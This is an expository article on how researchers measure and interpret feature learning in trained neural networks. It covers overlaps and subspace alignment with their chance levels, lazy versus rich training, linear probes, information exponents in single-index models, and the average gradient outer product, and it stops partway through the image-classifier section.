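# How feature learning in trained neural networks is measured and interpreted

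## What a learned feature is and how its presence is checked

Feature learning is the process by which a neural network, as it trains on a task, comes to represent properties of its input that matter for the task. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training using examples. Nobody specifies in advance what the units should respond to. A network that classifies photographs typically ends up with early units that respond to edges and later ones that respond to textures or parts of objects. A leading hypothesis is that feature learning accounts for much of the success of deep learning.

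Researchers do not agree on exactly what counts as a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a structure in the space of a layer's activations (the values its units take on a given input) that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) collects three more technical families of definitions, in one of which a feature is the sensitivity of the output to one of the network's parameters. Most experiments fit a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that the network's internal computation represents, often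 as a direction in the space of inputs or activations. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), researchers do agree on a minimum requirement for feature *learning*, which is that the hidden activations on a given input change from their values before training.

### A small network with a known answer

Most of the ideas needed to check for a feature already appear in a network with two layers. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit j has its own weight vector w_j, also d numbers long. The unit multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products (the dot product w_j·x), adds a constant b_j, and passes the result through an activation function σ. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer, or readout, multiplies each hidden unit's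 value by a coefficient a_j and adds everything up:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the training loss, which here is the average squared difference between f(x) and the correct answer on the training examples. The test error is the same average over inputs that training did not use. Experimenters save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training so they can later plot any measurement against training time.

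The weight vector w_j has as many entries as the input, so it can be treated as an arrow in input space. The dot product w_j·x depends only on how far x extends along that arrow. Moving x at right angles to w_j doesn't change the unit's value, so the unit responds only to the direction of w_j in the d-dimensional input space. The arrow's length matters much less, because with a ReLU, doubling w_j and b_j while halving a_j leaves the function unchanged.

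Nobody can write down the correct direction for "fur" in a network trained on photographs, so experimenters invent a task whose features they know. The experimenter picks a fixed network or function, called the teacher, and uses it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, then trains on those labels. Because the experimenter chose the teacher, they know exactly which properties the correct answer depends on (the target features) and can check geometrically whether the student found them.

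*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard version of this setup. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, the teacher has M hidden units, and the student has K, where K is at least M. In one run with 784 inputs and four hidden units in each network, every student unit at first overlapped about equally with every teacher unit, and the error plateaued for a long time. Then each student unit turned towards a single teacher unit, and the error dropped sharply. Detecting this alignment required examining the weights, because the error curve shows only the drop.

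Two choices affect what such experiments can show. One is to freeze the readout and train only the first layer, as Goldt and colleagues did in that run and as *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) does, so that anything the student learns must be in its hidden weights. The other is to draw a fresh example for every training step, which makes the mathematics tractable and is fairly close to how language models train. But the student then has no fixed training set to memorise, so it cannot fit its training data well and still perform poorly on new data. Experiments on memorisation therefore need a finite training set.

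### Overlap and subspace alignment

The simplest check for a single direction is the overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between a weight vector w and the target direction u:

overlap = w·u / (|w| |u|)

The overlap equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Suppose the input has two dimensions and the target is u = (1, 0), so the answer depends only on the first coordinate. A neuron with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and overlap 3/5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. If training moves the weights to (12, 5), the overlap rises to 12/13 = 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees. Some papers, including one by Goldt and colleagues, don't divide by the lengths, so their overlaps can grow when a weight vector gets longer, even if its direction doesn't change.

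Overlaps between individual neurons can understate what a student has learned when the output depends on several directions. For example, a teacher might compute x₁² + x₂² with one hidden unit for each coordinate, while a student's two units point along the diagonals and compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 before squaring. The student's squares also add up to x₁² + x₂², so it computes exactly the teacher's function, even though every overlap has a magnitude of only 0.71.

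Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) study a general form of this problem in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*. Their student sums the squares of its hidden units with equal coefficients, so rotating the hidden units among themselves never changes its output. The individual weight vectors are therefore arbitrary, and any score that depends on them partly reflects which rotation training happened to produce. The rotation does not change the subspace that the weight vectors span (in the example, the whole plane), so Ben Arous and colleagues compare that subspace with the teacher's.

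The rotation argument holds for squared units but not for ReLUs. If both networks in the example use ReLUs, the teacher's output on the input (1, −1) is 1 and the student's is 1.41. For ReLU networks, it can therefore be informative to check both whether the neurons lie in the right subspace and whether each one aligns with a teacher direction within it.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces line up. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in the student's subspace and a direction in the teacher's. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in each subspace. Subspace alignment is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For example, the teacher might depend on the horizontal plane in three dimensions, while the student's plane is tilted by 60 degrees around an axis the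 two planes share. The squared cosines are then 1 and 0.25, so the alignment is 0.625.

That average can be high even when the student has missed a direction altogether, so Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, also reports the smallest squared cosine. This is high only if the student has recovered every teacher direction, and it is 0.25 in the tilted-plane example. Other papers average the cosines without squaring them, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does for subspaces inside the language model Llama. The tilted plane would score 0.75 on that scale. Readers therefore need to know which average each paper uses before comparing alignment numbers.

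### Chance levels

An overlap or alignment means little without its chance level, the value that an untrained network would give. In two dimensions, an overlap of 0.6 is no evidence of learning, because a random vector has a root-mean-square overlap of 0.71 with any target. In 1,000 dimensions, where random overlaps are much smaller, the same 0.6 would be overwhelming evidence.

*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) and *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) both start from the fact that, in high dimensions, a neuron's random weights are almost at right angles to the target direction. If the weight vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. The overlap with a fixed target direction has the same typical size, which is 0.032 when d = 1,000.

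Researchers often look for the neuron with the largest overlap, though, and the largest overlap among many random neurons is higher than a typical one. Brito gives the approximation √(2 ln K / d) for the largest overlap among K random directions. For 10,000 neurons in 1,000 dimensions, this comes to 0.136, more than four times the single-neuron figure, before any training. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large K and gives a slightly high value here; the largest overlap would typically be between 0.12 and 0.13. Finding a neuron with an overlap of 0.13 in a trained layer of this size would therefore not be evidence that it had learned the feature.

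The same problem is worse for subspaces. With d inputs, a random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of any fixed direction, so the span of k random neurons has an expected alignment of k/d with the target. Once the layer has d linearly independent neurons, they span the entire input space, and the alignment is exactly 1 for every target, even if the network has learned nothing.

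| Measurement in 1,000 input dimensions | Typical value before training |
|---|---|
| Overlap of one neuron with the target | 0.03 |
| Largest overlap among 10,000 neurons | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Alignment of a ten-dimensional target with the span of 10 neurons | 0.01 |
| The same, with the span of 500 neurons | 0.5 |
| The same, with the span of 1,000 or more neurons | 1 |

Increasing the input dimension does not remove this effect if the layer grows with it. *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023) compares a random teacher with a random student, both with a number of neurons proportional to the dimension, and finds that their overlap as matrices tends to a positive limit, whereas the overlap of two single vectors would go to zero.

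A wide layer may span the whole space and still put most of its weight on a few directions, so the usual remedy is to use only the strongest r directions, where r is the dimension of the target. Kumar selects the r directions to which the network's output is most sensitive, using a matrix called the average gradient outer product (AGOP). The chance level for the average alignment then falls to r/d, however wide the layer is. Where no formula for the chance level is available, simulation can provide one. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, compares its measured values with those of 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same size.

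### Lazy and rich training

A low chance level rules out luck, but it does not measure how much the network had to change during training to fit the data. Some networks reduce their loss a great deal while their hidden units hardly change.

Simon and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that goes back to Chizat, Oyallon and Bach. A student network with 200 neurons learns to match a teacher network with three ReLU neurons and two-dimensional inputs. The experimenter multiplies the student's output by a constant α. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and gathered around the three teacher directions. With α = 30, they barely moved, but the loss still fell. The weights moved so little mostly because a large constant amplifies the effect of each change, so tiny changes across the 200 neurons are enough to correct the prediction, and training stops once the prediction is right.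 With a small constant, the weights have to change much more to have the same effect.

Training is called lazy when the hidden features barely change and rich when they change substantially. The difference is one of degree, and experimenters control it through the output scale or the size of the initial weights. Despite the name, a lazy network may reduce its loss quickly. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, dividing the readout by the square root of the width gives lazy training, and dividing it by the width gives rich training.

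Lazy training is much easier to analyse. If the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient, a list of how sensitive the output on x is to each parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. For example, correcting the network's answer on one photograph also shifts its answer on another if their NTK is large, but leaves it unchanged if their NTK is zero.

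In fully lazy training, this table of similarities stays as the architecture and random initial weights set it. For a squared loss and small training steps, this gives the same predictor as kernel regression, an older method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. A lazy network can thus fit data and even predict well, but only as far as its initial similarities suit the task. In rich training the similarities adapt, and how much the NTK changes is one common gauge of how far the features moved. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that even the fine-tuning of language models comes close to lazy training.

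### Probes and refits

Measuring overlap requires a known target direction and a layer that receives the input directly. Deeper layers receive the previous layer's activations, and the standard tool for studying them is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher freezes the network, records a layer's activations on many inputs, labels each input for some property, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, a single direction in that layer's activations can pick out the property. Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next.

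The probe is itself a trained model, so a sufficiently flexible one may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with two baselines, a probe on random representations and a probe trained on randomly assigned labels. The gap between the accuracy on real labels and on random ones serves the same purpose as the chance level does for overlap. They also note that a probe fitted at one checkpoint tends to degrade at another because the directions drift during training. Measurements over time have to account for this drift, for example by fitting a new probe at each checkpoint.

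A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the network may encode the information in a different form from the one the probe tests. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which could have meant that the network represented the board poorly or non-linearly. But linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent, so the network did represent the board linearly. In other cases, the representation is not a single direction. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

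Nor does a successful probe show that the network uses what the probe found. Later layers may ignore it. Amnesic probing is a test for use: take the direction w that the probe found, delete that component from the activations h,

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and run the rest of the network on h′. If performance falls substantially, the deleted information was contributing. Even this test is lopsided, as Barez and colleagues point out. Unchanged performance may only mean that the network holds a second copy elsewhere, and the deletion may leave traces of the property behind or damage neighbouring ones.

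A refit, like a probe, freezes the hidden layer and trains a new readout, but it trains that readout on the network's own task. The refit's error shows how well the current features could support the correct answer, whether or not the network's actual readout makes good use of them yet. This error has to be compared with the error from refitting the untrained network, because random features can already support a fair amount of prediction. Very large readout coefficients can amplify faint traces in the features, so Kumar keeps the comparison fair by rescaling the hidden units and applying the same limits on the coefficients at every checkpoint.

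### Four questions that need separate answers

Papers on feature learning often take a measurement of one thing as evidence of another. Four questions are worth keeping apart:

- Is the feature present? Overlap, subspace alignment and probes bear on this, each against its own chance level.
- Does the output depend on it? Answering this takes an intervention such as amnesic probing, or a measurement of the output's sensitivity to the feature.
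- How far did training move the features? This calls for a comparison with the same network before training, for instance through the change in its NTK.
- Does the network generalise, meaning does it perform well on inputs that it did not train on? Only the test error settles this, and the answer may depend on whether the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Göring and colleagues argue that the last two questions are separate, because a network that has changed its features more has not necessarily learned more. They distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the representation changed) from the quality of the features (how much they improve predictions on new data). In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), two-layer networks learned to classify clouds of random points at five settings from lazy to rich, and test accuracy was nearly identical at all five. In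 some regimes, ranking the settings by how much the weights changed put them in the wrong order, so even the amount of change is not straightforward to measure. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) reports a case in image classification where richer training made performance worse.

On some tasks, rich training also determines whether a network generalizes. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks to compute the exclusive-or of two properties of the input (true when exactly one of them holds) and left a region of the input space out of the training data. The rich networks gave correct answers in the missing region and the lazy ones did not. This test is harder than the usual one, which draws new inputs from the same distribution as the training set, and comparing ordinary test accuracy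 could have missed the difference.

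## One hidden direction: following a neuron's overlap with it

In the simplest task with a known feature, the correct answer depends on one direction in input space and nothing else. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The input x is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label is

y = g(u·x) + noise

Here u is a fixed direction of length 1, and the link function g turns the projection u·x into an answer. Choosing g(z) = z gives linear regression, while g(z) = z² gives phase retrieval, an imaging problem in which a detector records a wave's intensity but not its phase. In both cases the target feature is u·x, and a single overlap, written m below, measures how much of it a neuron has learned.

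### A long search, then a quick descent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, followed m through the training of a single neuron. This student computes g(w·x), so it already has the right link function and has to learn only the direction. Each training step draws a new example, computes the gradient of the squared error on it, moves w a small distance against the gradient, and rescales w to length 1. This is one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

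The overlap m starts near its chance level of 1/√d, which is about 0.032 when d = 1,000. For most link functions, it stays small for a long time and then climbs quickly towards 1. The search ends at weak recovery, which a procedure achieves if m exceeds a fixed positive threshold, such as 0.1, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The threshold can be small, but unlike the chance level, it must not shrink as d grows. Strong recovery means that m approaches 1.

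In simulations with 3,000 input dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues trained the student on 300,000 examples for g(z) = z² and 90 million for g(z) = z³ − 3z. In both cases, the search used nearly all of the examples, and the four runs for each function followed visibly different paths through it. When training started from an overlap of 0.5 instead, the runs converged quickly for both link functions and stayed close to a single predicted curve. This matches the theory, which shows that once m has passed a fixed level, getting it close to 1 takes at most a constant times d further examples, whatever the link function. Almost all of the difference in difficulty between tasks therefore comes from the search.

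### The information exponent

The length of the search depends on how g correlates with simple polynomials of its input. For normal inputs the natural set is the Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. Dividing the degree-k polynomial by √(k!) gives a normalised version, h_k. If z is standard normal, each h_k has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated. Any reasonable link function splits into a sum of them:

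g(z) = c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + c₃h₃(z) + …

The coefficient c_k is the average of g(z)h_k(z), so c₁ measures the linear part of g, c₂ the quadratic part, and so on.

Hermite polynomials are useful here because of how they behave when the student's direction differs from the true one. If w and u have overlap m, the average of h_k(w·x)h_k(u·x) is m^k, and polynomials of different degrees stay uncorrelated. The student's expected squared error is therefore

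2c₁²(1 − m) + 2c₂²(1 − m²) + 2c₃²(1 − m³) + … + noise variance

At the start of training in 1,000 dimensions, m is about 0.032, m² is 0.001 and m³ is 0.00003. Only the lowest degree present in g has much effect on the error at that point. Ben Arous and colleagues call this degree the information exponent, k. (The constant c₀ doesn't count.)

The exponent is 1 for g(z) = z, the ReLU and the sigmoid, because they all tend to increase with z. It is 2 for z² and |z|, which are symmetric and so have no linear part. The cubic z³ has exponent 1 because the average of z·z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z removes that correlation, and the resulting function, z³ − 3z, has exponent 3 and takes far longer to learn, even though its graph looks similar.

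### From the exponent to the number of examples

A rough calculation shows why. Near m = 0 the expected error is a constant minus something proportional to m^k, so its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). If the step size is δ/d, the average change in overlap per example is

change in m ≈ C (δ/d) m^(k−1)

where C depends on g. For k = 1 the push towards u is the same at every overlap, and m reaches a fixed level after about d/δ examples. For k = 2 the push is proportional to m, so m grows like a sum at compound interest. Getting from 1/√d to a fixed level then takes about (d/δ) log d examples. For k = 3 the push is proportional to m², which makes it 250 times weaker at m = 0.032 than at m = 0.5. Solving the equation for k of 3 or more gives about d^(k/2)/δ examples.

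That calculation leaves out noise, which limits the step size δ. Each example also shifts the overlap by a random amount of order δ/d, and over T examples these shifts add up, as in a random walk, to about δ√T/d. This sum must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, or the noise will overwhelm the signal, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Substituting this into T = d^(k/2)/δ gives T = d^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the push alone would need about 32,000 examples with δ = 1, but noise limits δ to about 0.032, which raises the number of examples needed to a million.

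| Information exponent | Example of g(z) | Order of examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, ReLU, z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², absolute value of z | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

These figures omit constants and some logarithmic factors. The simulations in 3,000 dimensions ran for roughly ten times as many examples as the formulas give. Ben Arous and colleagues also assume that the starting overlap is positive. This loses no generality for even link functions, because u and −u produce the same labels. It matters for z³ − 3z, because half of all random starts have negative overlap, which then drifts towards zero.

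Ben Arous and colleagues also proved that substantially fewer examples are not enough. Their proof covers only the version of SGD that rescales w after each step, so ordinary SGD might still have needed fewer. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) closes much of this gap by proving a lower bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, for unmodified one-pass SGD on a broad class of models, including deep networks.

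Their argument is that each update to a neuron is a multiple of the current input, so after T steps the weights equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of T random inputs. While the signal about the hidden direction u is weak, the multipliers hardly depend on u, and the sum behaves like a random walk with no preferred direction. The weight vector gets longer, but its overlap with u stays near 1/√d. A neuron can therefore move far from its starting point without learning anything about the target.

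### Using an example twice

A learner with unlimited computing time could find u from about d examples, whatever the link function. The training method is therefore the reason z³ − 3z requires a million examples in 1,000 dimensions.

Training takes so many examples because of the form of the gradient. With squared error, the label enters the gradient only as y multiplied by some function of x, so the average over many examples depends on the label only through how y itself correlates with functions of the input. For y = z³ − 3z, the correlations with z and z² are zero, but the average of y³z is 324. Replacing every label by its cube would therefore give a task with information exponent 1.

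In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a second measure of difficulty, the generative exponent k*, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is 2 for polynomials that are even functions and 1 for all other polynomials, of any degree. It can be higher for other functions. For example, it is 4 for z²exp(−z²), and for the parity of several bits (discussed in a later section) it equals the number of bits. Damian and colleagues showed that two broad classes of efficient algorithm need at least about d^(k*/2) examples. They also gave an algorithm that needs no more than that, or about d examples when k* is 1 or 2.

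Their algorithm transforms the labels explicitly, but gradient descent can produce a similar effect if it takes two steps on the same example. The first step changes w by an amount proportional to yx, which shifts w·x by an amount proportional to y‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is about d. The gradient in the second step depends on this shifted value and is again multiplied by y, so expanding it produces terms in y², y³ and higher powers. If the second step used a new example, the shift would be much smaller, because two random inputs are almost at right angles, and it would involve the old label instead of the new one.

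Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repetita Iuvant* that, for every polynomial link function, stepping twice on each example with suitable step sizes achieves weak recovery with about d(log d)² examples. For z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 48,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million for one-pass SGD.

The procedure works only if the first of the two steps is large enough. In *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025), the term containing y^j carries a factor of (ηd)^(j−1), where η is the learning rate of that first step. If η is of order 1/d, the higher powers of y are large enough to help find the hidden direction. If η is much smaller, they become negligible, and the procedure needs as many examples as one-pass SGD even though it uses each example twice. This may explain why the best known guarantees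 for training on a whole dataset in tiny steps still depend on the information exponent.

Tsiolis and colleagues also found an alternative to updating the hidden weights twice. It updates the readout first, with learning rate η, and then uses the new readout and the same example to update the hidden weights. This adds a term in y², the square of the label, to the update. For z³ − 3z, y² has information exponent 2, and the number of examples needed is the smaller of d² and d/η², up to logarithmic factors. In 1,000 dimensions, that number stays at a million until η passes about 0.03. It falls to 100,000 at η = 0.1 and approaches 1,000 as η approaches 1. A simulation with one neuron and 50 dimensions showed the same two regimes. A long plateau in the overlap can therefore result from a learning rate that is too low, even when the feature and the data stay the same.

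Transforming the labels cannot explain every benefit of reuse. For an even link function such as z², no transformation brings the exponent below 2. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied this case with training that uses the entire dataset at every step and rewards agreement between prediction and label. With g(z) = z², full-batch training still needed about d log d examples, because a few examples with very large labels dominated the gradient. Capping z² at a fixed level reduced this to about d examples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d for the capped function. In 1,000 dimensions the saving is only a factor of about 7, but it persists when the steps are infinitely small, so it must come from a different mechanism than the powers of y.

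### A whole layer after one gradient step

The analysis so far tracks one neuron over many steps. Other work studies a single gradient step on a whole layer, using all the training data at once. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) considered a network with N hidden neurons trained on n examples, where N and n grow in proportion to d. They froze the readout at small random values, took one gradient step on the hidden weights, and then refitted the readout on fresh examples.

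The gradient for neuron j averages, over the examples, the product of the prediction error, the readout coefficient a_j, the slope of the activation function and the input x. Before training the output is close to zero, so the error is essentially the label. Replacing the slope by its average value μ also changes little when d is large. The update is then

change in w_j ≈ η μ a_j b, where b = (1/n)(y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n)

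Every neuron moves along the same vector b, and only the distance and the sign vary. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one, so the update to the whole layer is very nearly rank one.

The vector b is useful because the average of yx is c₁u. With finitely many examples b is a noisy estimate of that direction, and its overlap with u approaches

|c₁| / √(c₁² + (d/n)(V + s²))

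where V is the variance of g(u·x) and s² is the variance of the noise. For a noiseless ReLU target with its mean subtracted, the overlap is 0.65 when there are as many examples as dimensions and 0.94 when there are ten times as many. If c₁ = 0 it tends to zero. One step in this regime can therefore find the target direction only when the information exponent is 1, which fits the table above, since n is only of order d.

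#### The spike in the singular values

Someone who didn't know u could still detect this change from the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Before training, with N = d, these values all lie between 0 and about 2. The gradient step leaves this bulk of values unchanged, but it can push one value, called a spike, above it.

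Ba and colleagues calculated when this happens, measuring the size of the update by its largest singular value. When N = d, an update of size below 1 produces no spike, and the leading singular vector has no overlap with u in the limit. An update of size 2 produces a spike at 2.5, and the squared overlap between the spike's singular vector and u is 0.75 times the squared overlap between b and u. In the ReLU example with ten times as many examples as dimensions, this gives an overlap of about 0.81.

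Each readout coefficient is about 1/√N, so with N = d = 1,000 the same update raises a typical neuron's overlap with the hidden direction only from 0.03 to about 0.07. The largest overlap among 1,000 random neurons is already above 0.1. Checking neurons one by one would therefore miss a change that is obvious in the layer as a whole.

Learning can also happen without a spike. Ba and colleagues proved that when the target has a linear part and the activation function is odd (flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output), one step of any fixed positive size lowers the test error of the refitted network, even if the step is too small to produce a spike.

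#### Why the size of the step matters

A small step, one whose η stays fixed as the network grows, improves the features, but Ba and colleagues showed that the refitted network still cannot beat the best linear predictor, a weighted sum of the raw inputs. For the ReLU target, a linear predictor can explain about 73 per cent of the variance, so the network leaves at least the other 27 per cent unexplained. The limit still applies after several small steps, as long as their number doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

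The m^k rule suggests why. After a small step, each neuron's overlap with u is still of order 1/√d, so its correlation is of order 1/√d with the linear part of the target and only 1/d with the quadratic part. When a readout combines about d neurons, the squared correlations sum to a constant for the linear part but only to about 1/d for the quadratic part, and this second sum vanishes in high dimensions. To the readout, each hidden unit behaves like a linear function of the input plus random noise. Ba and colleagues proved this property, called Gaussian equivalence, for odd activation functions.

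A large step, with η of order √N, moves a typical neuron by about its own length. Its overlap with u becomes a constant, well above chance, and Gaussian equivalence no longer holds. Neuron j now computes approximately σ(κ_j u·x + ξ_j), where κ_j depends on its readout coefficient during the step and ξ_j comes from its random starting weights. Averaging over neurons with similar κ smooths out the random part and leaves a non-linear function of u·x. When both σ and g are the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, the average over neurons with κ near √3 matches the target function exactly. The test error then falls in proportion to d/n and vanishes with enough data. When both are the hyperbolic tangent, the network also beats the linear limit, though the result does not guarantee that its error vanishes. Ba and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the choice of σ and g, and that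 many targets will need more than one step.

Between these two extremes, the network gains access to higher degrees one at a time. In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) let η grow as n^α and examined the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per example and one column per neuron. For α below 1/4, the matrix has one spike, which carries the linear feature b·x. Between 1/4 and 1/3, a second spike appears and carries (b·x)². Further spikes follow as α approaches 1/2. They all carry powers of the same projection, so several spikes here don't mean the network has found several directions.

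To test whether the second spike affects predictions, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with the same linear part and total variance. The remainder was noise in one target and a quadratic function of u·x in the other. With 1,000 examples, 500 neurons and 300 dimensions, the errors on the two targets fell together as η grew, until η reached about n^(1/4), or 5.6. Beyond that point, the error on the quadratic target dropped below the error on the noisy one, as the theory predicts. If the target has no linear part, the step brings no improvement in the limit.

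Reusing data also removes that restriction for a whole layer. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, added a second gradient step. If this step uses a fresh batch of examples, the layer still learns only directions along which the target has a linear part. Reusing the first batch, with suitable sizes for both steps, means the layer can also learn directions with a higher information exponent. The second step can produce several spikes in the weights, whereas the first produces at most one. If the two step sizes grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, the number of spikes is α₂/(1/2 − α₁) rounded down, so α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45 give two.

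### From overlap to test error

How good is an overlap of 0.9? The answer depends on the shape of the link function as well as on the angle. Suppose that the target is a single normalised Hermite polynomial, h_k(u·x), and that the network sees the input only through one neuron with overlap m. Since h_k(w·x) and h_k(u·x) have correlation m^k, the best possible prediction from w·x is m^k h_k(w·x). It leaves unexplained a fraction

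1 − m^(2k)

of the target's variance. This assumes an ideal readout and an activation function that lets the readout construct h_k, so a real network with the same overlap can only do worse.

| Overlap | Unexplained, k = 1 | Unexplained, k = 2 | Unexplained, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

An overlap of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. That error in direction leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained for a linear target and nearly half for a cubic one, because a function that oscillates more is more sensitive to an error in its input. Reducing the unexplained fraction to 5 per cent requires an angle of about 13 degrees for a linear target and about 7.5 degrees for a cubic one.

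The effect is stronger at the start of training. In 1,000 dimensions, an overlap of 0.2 is six times the chance level, but for k = 3 even an ideal readout could use it to explain only 0.006 per cent of the variance. Measuring overlap can therefore detect progress long before the test error noticeably falls.

Most link functions mix several degrees. The total unexplained fraction is then the average of the fractions for each degree, weighted by that degree's share of the variance. The ReLU target's variance is about 73 per cent linear and 23 per cent quadratic, with the rest at higher degrees. At an overlap of 0.9, about 24 per cent of the target's variance is unexplained, which is closer to the linear figure than to the quadratic one.

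A network can have good features and still have a high error if its readout is poor. The student that Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath studied always outputs g(w·x) without rescaling it, so for a pure degree-k target its error is 2(1 − m^k) times the variance. For k = 3, the error exceeds the variance until the overlap m reaches 0.79. Until then, the student does worse than a constant prediction equal to the average label, even when its direction is far better than chance. Refitting the readout would scale the prediction down by m^k and remove the excess error.

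The formula also describes only one neuron, and a layer can do better by averaging. Suppose 100 neurons each have an overlap of 0.2 with u, and the rest of each weight vector points in an independent random direction. An equal-weight average of their outputs, suitably scaled, explains about 81 per cent of the variance of a linear target, compared with 4 per cent for one neuron. For k = 3, the same average explains only about 0.6 per cent, because each neuron's correlation with the target is 0.2³, or 0.008, and averaging 100 of them still leaves far more noise than signal. Explaining even half of the variance this way would take roughly 16,000 neurons.

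## Image classifiers: comparing weights with what the output depends on

In a network that classifies photographs, there is no known direction u to check the neurons against. Researchers can still compare the input directions that the trained network's first layer amplifies with those its output is sensitive to. In 2022 one group proposed that training makes the two match, and that this is how networks learn features. Later work has tested when the match holds, why it arises and what can be concluded from it.

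### Two matrices for a tiny network

Let W be the first layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron. The neural feature matrix is WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and it has one row and one column per input coordinate. For a direction z of length 1, zᵀWᵀWz equals |Wz|², which measures how strongly the layer amplifies that direction.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) uses the gradient ∇f(x) with respect to the input, a list of how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. (The NTK uses the gradient with respect to the parameters instead.) Multiplying this list by its own transpose gives a matrix of the same size as WᵀW, and the AGOP is the average over the training inputs:

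AGOP = (1/n) [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(x_n)∇f(x_n)ᵀ]

The number zᵀ(AGOP)z is then the output's average squared sensitivity to a small move along z.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) whose inputs fall equally often in each of the four quadrants of the plane. The two neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity matrix. The gradient is (1, 1) when both coordinates are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. Averaging the outer products of these four gradients gives an AGOP with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5).

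The average squared sensitivity is 0.75 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and 0.25 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The layer amplifies both diagonals equally, so the two matrices differ.

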